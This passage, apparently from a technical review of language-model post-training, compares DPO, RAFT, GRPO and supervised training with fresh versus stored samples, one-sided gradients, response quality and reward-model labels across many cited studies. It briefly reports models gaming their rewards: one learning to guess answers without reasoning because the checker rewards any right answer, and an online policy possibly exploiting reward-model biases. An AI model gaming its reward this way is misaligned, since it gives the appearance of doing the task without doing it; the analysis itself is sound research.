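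The small average interaction at 14B also combines large interactions of opposite sign. On a test set of hard comparisons, where even the wrong solutions pass at least 70% of the tests, DPO-Think, RAFT and GRPO all scored between 65 and 68, while supervised training scored 48.5. Either feature alone was enough, and the interaction was −17.4. On a test set with misleading additions, such as false comments that the correct code has an error, GRPO beat RAFT by 21.6 points and DPO-Think beat supervised training by only 12.0, so the interaction was +9.6. At 7B, the interaction was likewise negative on hard comparisons (−15.5) and positive on misleading additions (+4.0). Whether the two features substitute for each other therefore depends on the test set as well as the model.

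### What else differed between these runs

Much of the large interaction at 1.5B comes from unfinished answers. The small DPO-Think model often wrote on without stopping, and only 43% of its responses contained a valid choice, compared with 73% for RAFT and 99% for GRPO. Calculated from the published figures, accuracy among valid responses was about 49% for DPO-Think, 44% for RAFT and 45% for GRPO. This isn't a fair ranking, because the models may have finished more often on easier questions. But it suggests that fresh samples mainly taught the small model to finish its answers, which is little evidence of how well it judged code. At 14B, at least 96% of responses were valid under each of these three methods, so the gaps there need another explanation.

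The stored data could also explain why fresh samples seemed to matter less in larger models. Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew the incorrect responses equally from the 1.5B, 7B and 14B starting models. They don't give the split for correct responses, but larger models answer correctly more often and may have supplied most of them. If so, the stored correct responses were closer to what the 14B model would write than to what the 1.5B model would write. Training each model on responses from its own starting version would separate the effect of model size from the effect of this mismatch.

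RAFT also differed from GRPO in its training setup, with twice the learning rate and no KL penalty. It discarded many of its samples, keeping at most five correct responses per prompt. If it used the same number of prompts as GRPO, it kept at most 320 responses per update, while GRPO could learn from 1,024.

Without that limit of five, RAFT imitated every correct response, and the 14B model scored 51.2 instead of 67.2. The 16-point gain from the limit is larger than the gap between RAFT and GRPO, and it involves no negative gradient. A likely reason for the gain is that a loss without a baseline picks up noise from prompts the model always solves, which are more common with larger models.

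The same noise may explain why RAFT became less stable as models got larger. Its training reward rose steadily at 1.5B but levelled off or fell in the larger models, while GRPO's kept rising. Venkatkrishna and colleagues credit the negative samples with stabilising the larger models. That is plausible, but RAFT's higher learning rate and lack of a KL penalty could also have contributed to its instability.

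The models also ranked all the candidates, and their agreement with the true order was scored on a scale where 100 is perfect. The gap between GRPO and RAFT was 7.2 points at 1.5B, 11.7 at 7B and 10.8 at 14B. The gap was largest at 7B, although the paper describes it as growing steadily. The paper gives no ranking scores for supervised training, so one cell of the comparison is empty on this measure.

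Batch-online GRPO scored 5 to 10 points below GRPO, a much larger gap than the staleness experiments suggest, since samples a few updates old did little harm there. But the batch-online run also used a different clipping rule, based on the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not run DPO on fresh pairs, which would have changed the source of the samples without changing the loss.

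A repeat with another 7B model, Olmo 3, omitted supervised training, so it can't show an interaction. GRPO beat RAFT by 5.4 points, less than half the gap in the original 7B model. The gain from negatives may be similar across sizes within one model family but vary between families.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Other studies keep the samples fresh and change only which answers the model learns from. Their conclusions depend on how many tries the model gets. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single response, while pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is right. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$,

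$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A problem that the model solves in 2% of samples adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the pass@256 for that problem is over 99%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that the model can still produce a right answer to most problems, even if only rarely.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. One run used only the right answers, raising their probability, and another used only the wrong answers, lowering theirs. A third, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both but gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

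| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one try per problem, the methods differ by at most 2.5 points on MATH. With 256 tries (pass@256), the model trained only on right answers did worse than the model it started from, while the one trained only on wrong answers did no worse. AIME has only 30 problems, so its ten-point gap at pass@256 amounts to three problems. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, fell quickly when training used only right answers and hardly changed when it used only wrong ones.

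Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the alternatives gain probability in proportion to how likely they already are, which preserves variety. Raising the probability of a right token takes probability from all the others, including ones that would also have led to a right answer.

That account is correct for one sample, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two runs have the same expected gradient on strictly fresh samples, by the baseline identity.

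The difference must therefore come from something the expected gradient leaves out. Noise is a likely candidate. On a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, the first run trains on about seven of the eight responses and the second on about one. The first run keeps reinforcing whichever solutions it happened to draw, even after the model has mastered the problem, which could narrow its output. Staleness is another candidate, since each batch appears to have been used for four updates. Marek and Ryabinin showed that, on stale samples, positive rewards pull the policy towards the sampler and negative rewards push it away.

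Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test on three models and found that the result didn't generalise. They compared the one-sided runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only right or only wrong answers improved the reward, but less than training on both, and training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO at pass@32. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on right answers alone taught the model to guess without reasoning, and training on wrong answers alone led to garbled text. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning. The guessing also shows that a checker can reward a right answer however the model reached it.

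Besides their models, the two studies differ in their training setups. Tang, Zhan and colleagues split each batch into 16 minibatches instead of four, so their samples were staler, and a negative gradient is harder to control on stale samples. They also trained for 300 steps, and Zhu and colleagues report that their own negative-only training got worse after hundreds of updates, while Weighted-REINFORCE didn't. In Tang, Zhan and colleagues' tests, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point on average with each of the three models. A small weight on right answers may be enough to prevent the decline.

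Mu and colleagues used the same distilled 7B model and got a different result. Before training, the model scored 55.3 on AIME 2024 and 82.7 on AMC 2023, two mathematics competitions. Training on wrong answers alone gave scores of 54.9 and 85.1, about the same as training on both right and wrong answers (54.4 and 84.9). Training on right answers alone lowered the scores to 49.2 and 80.0.

The disagreement may come from how the experiments treat problems with only wrong responses. Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's advantages before deleting the right responses, so these problems had no effect on training. Tang, Zhan and colleagues followed Zhu and colleagues' method, which lowers the probability of every wrong response to these problems. If the model never solves a problem, those updates are noise. An experiment that changed only the treatment of these problems could test this explanation.

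In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts for which every response was wrong, and that RAFT was competitive with GRPO and PPO. RAFT discards these prompts automatically because they have no correct responses to imitate. *Aletheia* found a large gap between RAFT and GRPO, however, so discarding these prompts doesn't make the two methods perform equally on every task.

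*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also limits the influence of hopeless prompts. It covers checkers whose "wrong" verdicts are trustworthy but whose "right" verdicts may not be. Its method trains only on answers marked wrong and gives each prompt less weight as more of its responses fail. It had the best average pass@16 of the reinforcement-learning methods tested on two models. It came second in only one of ten comparisons, on the benchmark where the checker missed the largest share of wrong answers.

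All of these one-sided experiments use only fresh samples, so they can't show whether the effect of the negative gradient depends on the source of the samples.

### A positive-only loss with different samples

Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested the opposite case: they kept the loss positive-only and changed the source of the training responses. They wanted reasoning models to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. A response earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and 0 otherwise. With this reward and no baseline or KL penalty, the policy gradient becomes supervised training on the model's own short, correct responses.

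The first run used fresh samples throughout. The comparison run had seven rounds, to match 350 steps. In each round, the model sampled responses to as many questions as 50 steps would use, then trained for one pass on the short, correct ones. On MATH-500, the 7B model trained on fresh samples soon gave much shorter answers and stayed accurate. With the larger, staler batches, its answers shortened only modestly and its accuracy fell substantially.

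DPO on mathematics tolerated stale samples much better in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment than the positive-only loss did in Zhao, Chen and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that a positive-only loss needs fresher samples, as Noukhovitch and colleagues found with Best-of-2. But the two experiments had different goals, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues didn't run a contrastive loss on their stale batches.

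Varying the sampling temperature was a second way to change the source of responses. At a temperature of 1, responses follow the policy's own probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. At 0.3 and 0.6, answers became too short and accuracy fell or collapsed. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at 0.3 picks the first 79% of the time. A policy that fully imitated those samples would give that token a probability of 79%, and 99% after a second round of sampling and imitation, even if both tokens led to right answers. Samples from the current policy can therefore still be off-policy, and repeated imitation increases the error.

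With fresh samples at the right temperature, the positive-only loss did not reduce the share of problems solved at least once in many tries. For the 7B model, across five mathematics benchmarks, that share rose from 84.6% to 85.7%, while accuracy went from 73.3% to 72.8% and average response length fell from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens. This differs from Zhu and colleagues' result, perhaps because the model only had to shift towards shorter versions of solutions it could already produce.

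ThinkPrune, an earlier method, uses the same kind of length limit with reinforcement learning that includes negatives. It reached 69.7% accuracy with 4,188 tokens. Its negative gradient also lowers the probability of correct answers that run slightly over the limit, much as preference training can lower the probability of a good response that lost to a better one. However, ThinkPrune also normalises rewards within each group and uses a KL penalty, so the negatives may not be the reason it did worse. The study has no run with stored samples and a negative gradient.

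*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much of GRPO's lead over imitation can be recovered with fresher samples and no negatives. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task, either with GRPO or by imitating correct responses selected by the same checker. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher. Sampling and imitating in three rounds closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%. The remaining 7.7 points could come from the negative gradient or from samples that were still stale. The study cannot separate these because it has neither a positive-only run on fully fresh samples nor a run with negatives on stored samples.

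## Response quality and labels as rival explanations

An experiment that replaces stored samples with fresh ones usually also changes the quality of the training responses and the source of their labels. A policy that improves during training generates better responses to train on. Fresh responses can't be labeled in advance, so a reward model has to label them. Either change could produce a gain that looks like a benefit of on-policy sampling.

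### Training one model on another's outputs

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tried to separate the origin of responses from their quality with two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. Before training began, each model wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in seven languages, and a reward model scored them. Supervised training used only the highest-scoring of these responses for each prompt. DPO paired it with another that scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average.

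Zhang and colleagues then trained EuroLLM-9B on aya-3B's outputs. They used both losses with both sources, which gives four combinations. For each combination, the table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's score on EuroEval, a collection of tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. Each figure is an average over the seven languages, calculated here from the published figures.

| Training | Own outputs | aya-3B's outputs |
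|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one language at a time | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| Supervised, all languages together | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO, one language at a time | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| DPO, all languages together | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Swapping the generator lowered scores by about four points in one case and nearly seven in the other under supervised training, but by less than one point under DPO. DPO raised the score in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training regime with the model's own outputs and in 8 of 14 with aya-3B's, a smaller difference than the sharp contrast Zhang and colleagues describe. Much of the remaining difference comes from Italian, which has only three tests and very unstable results. Without Italian, training on one language at a time gains 0.2 points from either source.

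The four cells therefore show a negative interaction, in which a model's own samples matter much more for imitation than for a contrastive loss. Part of this difference may come from update size, since supervised training used a learning rate 40 times DPO's. DPO may have lost little on aya-3B's outputs because it changed the model little.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the gap comes from the origin of the data rather than its quality, because the effect appears whichever model supplies the off-policy responses. But they report the swap in only one direction, and response quality also differed in that comparison. At the start, aya-3B performed worse than EuroLLM-9B in all seven languages, and the reward model gave its responses lower average scores in each of them.

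The sampling temperature also differed, at 0.1 for aya-3B and 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. At 0.1, the 64 responses to a prompt tend to be nearly alike, so the best one is little better than the average and the two responses in a pair differ little. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM-9B's outputs would be a better test, because the off-policy responses would then be the better ones.

Response quality also complicates a small comparison of offline and online DPO on the Danish tests. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. But the online run chose its winners from 16 responses instead of the offline run's 64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 only 1.8, so the offline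 run probably had better winners. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive because it covers one language and uses fewer samples.

### Better winners and worse losers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied response quality directly. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO on different pairs of ranks. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The starting model scored 12.7%.

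On UltraFeedback, when the loser was always the worst response, improving the winner from the second-worst response to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the winner was always the best response, making the loser worse raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, better winners raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, and changing the loser moved it by less than two points, in no clear direction.

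Improving the winner while the loser stays the same also widens the gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built datasets with similar gaps but different levels of quality. Better pairs raised the win rate by 8.7 percentage points when the gap was large and by 7.1 when it was small. Keeping the same winners and widening the gap by changing the losers raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points. Each extra reward-model point for the winner raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points, while each extra point of gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9.

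They support the result with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If winners and losers are independent draws from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a response that is twice as common among winners as among losers has its weight multiplied by about 1,000. But halving a response's frequency among losers has the same effect as doubling it among winners, so the formula alone doesn't make winners more important. Pan and colleagues add that two sets of losers can give similar policies if they differ only where winners are rare. Whether they do depends on the data, so the experiments are better evidence.

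The last experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that the source of the rejected responses matters more than their quality. They mixed in rejected responses sampled from the policy, while the average reward of the chosen responses stayed the same. With good chosen responses, mixing in 10% on-policy rejected responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any they got by making stored rejected responses worse. With poor chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The other benchmarks changed less, and truthfulness fell by about two points with the good chosen responses.

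So better preferred responses can't fully explain why on-policy data help. The result also fits the finding by Tang, Guo and colleagues that pairs work better when one response comes from the starting policy.

### When online DPO amounts to imitation

Pan and colleagues also argue that online DPO reduces to supervised training on the chosen responses. Their theorem covers the case where the chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model, and only the rejected responses are freshly sampled from the policy.

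The argument uses the same fact as REINFORCE's baseline. DPO weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta h$ is small. With $g(y)$ again standing for the gradient of a response's log-probability, the expected update is then

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)]-\mathbb{E}[g(y_l)]\Big)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)],$$

because the gradient averages to zero over fresh samples. The push on the losers cancels out, and imitation of the winners remains. The next term in the approximation adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. Swamy and colleagues prove an exact version for a loss whose weight doesn't fade, which pairs human-written responses with the policy's own.

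In the experiments, the two methods gave similar results. Online DPO with fixed winners reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for supervised training on the same winners. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. Pan and colleagues call the results nearly identical, but DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across five benchmarks. The negative gradient may therefore have had a small benefit that the approximation leaves out.

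The approximation requires $\beta h$ to be small, not just $\beta$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the winner has 200 tokens. If each of those tokens becomes about 10% more likely than under the reference while the loser's probability doesn't change, the pair loses about three quarters of its weight. The theorem therefore describes early training better than late training.

Ordinary online DPO breaks the other assumption, because the policy generates both responses and the reward model's scores determine which one wins. The losers' average gradient is then not zero but equal and opposite to the winners'. While the weights are equal, the update still points in the direction of imitating the winners, but these winners improve as the policy does, whereas a fixed set of winners limits how far imitation can go. Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem to support their online DPO result, but it doesn't apply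 directly because the policy generated its own winners in that run.

When Pan and colleagues kept the best winners fixed, even DPO on stored losers was hardly better than imitation, at 36.5% compared with 35.8%. Tajwar and colleagues found a much larger advantage for DPO over Pref-FT on UltraFeedback. The two studies used different models and measures, but the quality of the winners is a likely reason for the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' winners were the best of five responses and far better than what the model wrote before training, so imitating them gave most of the available gain. Across Zhang and colleagues' four conditions, DPO's lead over imitation was largest when the winners came from the weaker model.

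DPO and Pref-FT train on the same preferred responses, so response quality doesn't undermine the comparison between them. But the measured benefit of a negative gradient on stored data depends on how much better those responses are than the policy's own.

### Why Llama-3 and Zephyr gave opposite results

Whether a model's own samples make better training data than stored responses depends on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* measured how many points one round of DPO on each dataset added to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own samples and 3.1 from the stored UltraFeedback pairs, a ratio of 3. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from its own samples and 12.7 from the stored pairs, a ratio of 0.4.

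PairRM, a small preference model, labelled the responses from both sources, and the prompts were the same, so neither the labeller nor the prompts can explain the difference. The policy generated its samples once per round, at the start. The table gives the win rates after one and two rounds.

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
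| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Zephyr at first gained more from stored pairs than from its own samples, but this reversed after one round on stored pairs. Training on its own samples then added 12.5 points, while another round on stored pairs added only 3.0. Repetition may explain some of the reversal, because the second stored round appears to reuse the pairs from the first. Stored pairs still added 8.5 points when Zephyr had previously trained only on its own samples.

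The paper explains the pattern with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about what the labeller prefers and benefits from training on diverse responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits from training on high-quality ones. By this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage because it had already been through preference training, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second.

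To test the account without relying on Zephyr's own samples, the researchers trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. Like the UltraFeedback pairs, these were off-policy for Zephyr, but their quality was higher. With a correction for length, a GPT-4 judge preferred a random Llama-3 response to the UltraFeedback winner 58.8% of the time. Training on the Llama-3 pairs in the first round added 5.4 points, less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. Training on them after a round on UltraFeedback added 8.6 points.

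The first of these results seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues, since better responses led to a smaller gain. The paper attributes the smaller gain to diversity, which it measures as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. This is closer to contrast within a pair than to variety across the dataset. Llama-3 generated both responses to each prompt, so they were probably much alike, whereas UltraFeedback's came from different models. Pan and colleagues also point out that DPO gets little signal when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same. Response quality may therefore matter most once the pairs have enough contrast.

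A simple test is meant to show which stage a model is in. It compares the model's own responses with the stored ones on 2,000 prompts and counts how often PairRM prefers each source. If the model's own responses win more than half the time, the model should train on them. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round on stored pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. (The paper's formula for this share swaps the two sources, but its interpretation of the scores matches this reading.)

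With two further models included, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test identified the better data source for DPO at 14 of 15 starting points. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. PairRM ranked Zephyr's responses above the stored ones, but training on the stored pairs still improved it more. With GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr's responses beat the stored ones only 46% of the time, so PairRM had probably overrated them.

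The stage test in effect compares the quality of the policy's responses with the quality of those in the dataset. Its success suggests that on-policy data tend to work better when the policy's responses are already better than the dataset's. This weakens any general claim that a model's own samples are better training data, and it explains why Llama-3 and Zephyr could give different results with the same loss and labeller.

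One comparison in the same paper still favours the model's own samples. After the round on stored pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on its own responses and 8.6 from training on Llama-3's. Llama-3's responses were probably at least as good, since its win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.6% and Zephyr's was then 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a swap like this, in which the off-policy responses are no worse than the model's own. But the advantage depends on the correction for length. Without it, the two versions of Zephyr won 36.9% and 37.0% of comparisons.

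### Which comparisons survive a difference in quality

Changes in response quality weaken simple comparisons of online and offline training. In the online run by Tang, Guo and colleagues, and in the five rounds of fresh sampling by Kim and colleagues, the policy's responses improved during training, while the offline policy trained on the same responses throughout. Some of the benefit credited to fresh samples may therefore have come from better preferred responses. The same applies to the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, where the offline responses all came from the starting model.

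Response quality makes the shuffled replay result much harder to explain, because shuffled replay used exactly the same responses as the online run, so their average quality was the same, yet it still fell well short under IPO on most tasks. Tang and colleagues' pairs from a strong policy also gave poor results despite their high quality.

In the experiments on forgetting, the stored answers were correct and came from stronger models than the one being trained, so poor quality can't explain why they caused more forgetting.

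### What a reward model could add

A reward model can label new responses, but it adds no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues began with a case in which these labels can't help.

A policy can itself serve as a reward model if the reward of a response is its log-probability. Fitting this reward to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula gives some policy $\hat\pi$. The other route is to fit a separate reward model $\hat r$ first, and then find the policy that maximises reward plus entropy:

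$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\hat r(x,y)).$$

If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, fitting the pairs gives $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, up to a constant for each prompt. Exponentiating the reward then recovers $\hat\pi$, so both methods give the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence between DPO and RLHF with a reference policy. Both results assume exact optimisation.

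In their summarisation experiments, online DPO nevertheless beat offline DPO, although the reward model had the same architecture as the policy apart from one extra layer. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the stored pairs did. The reward model was trained only on those pairs, so it had learned something from them that the policy hadn't learned through offline DPO.

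Swamy and colleagues considered a difference in regularisation, but this was unlikely to be the main reason because both runs used the same DPO loss and KL weight. They also considered whether extra labelled samples, even redundant ones, make good policies easier to find. To test this, they added prompts that nearly tripled the data for online DPO, but the win rate hardly changed.

Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO didn't depend on the wide mix of sources in the original human preference data. Swamy and colleagues trained both the reward model and the policy on only the GPT-4o-labelled summaries from the starting model, and a further round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy. This is evidence against explaining the advantage by reward models making better use of diverse data than policies do.

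They then compared three kinds of reward model, all trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The first gave each response a single score. The second summed the log-probabilities that a policy assigned to the response's tokens, and the third subtracted a reference policy's sum from that total, as DPO does. The single-score model was best and DPO's version worst, both at predicting held-out preferences and at picking from many new summaries. The reward was harder to learn when it had to be expressed through a policy's log-probabilities.

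### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, whereas finding a route from any starting point requires a policy that gives the right direction in every cell.

The reward model and the policy may be able to represent the same functions, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule for judging responses from a limited set of pairs. Offline DPO has to search directly among all possible policies for a good one. Online training first learns the reward model, and then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to fitting the pairs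 directly within that smaller set of policies, provided that the second step loses nothing.

To show that summaries are easier to judge than to write, they varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one of the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This shows that a small model can judge summaries well, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to write.

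The hypothesis predicts that the online advantage will disappear when judging a response is no easier than writing one. The equivalence theorem describes the limiting case, in which the reward model is no easier to learn than the policy, and online and offline training produce the same policy. Swamy and colleagues describe the hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it and don't claim to have proved it.

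If they are right, part of the on-policy advantage comes from the reward model. Its scores on fresh samples give the policy information that the reward model learned from the human judgements. A policy trained offline on those judgements doesn't get this benefit, even if the stored responses are as good as the fresh ones.

Their main experiment fits that reading because its 25 "online" samples per prompt all came from the policy before training. The experiment differed from offline DPO in the source of the responses, the source of the labels and the quality of the winners. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 25 samples would score about two standard deviations above the policy's average, so Pan and colleagues' findings on winners may also explain some of the gain.

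Lanchantin and colleagues built their offline dataset in almost the same way and used the same reward model in their online runs. The reward model's advantage over the original labels therefore can't explain the large further gain they got from refreshing the samples.

The label problem therefore weakens comparisons in which only the fresh samples get labels from a learned model. These include the main comparison by Tang, Guo and colleagues, which used gold labels offline and proxy labels online, and Tajwar and colleagues' DPO runs on the length tasks. It doesn't affect Tajwar and colleagues' bandit, which used the true reward to score every response, or their batch-size experiments, which used the same model to score fresh and stale responses. It also doesn't affect comparisons of two losses on the same labelled pairs.

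Shuffled replay is the most direct evidence that the reward model is not the whole explanation, because the policy had all of the proxy's labels and still fell short under IPO. The policy could make full use of whatever the proxy had learned from the human preferences only when the labels applied to responses the policy was likely to write at that point in training.
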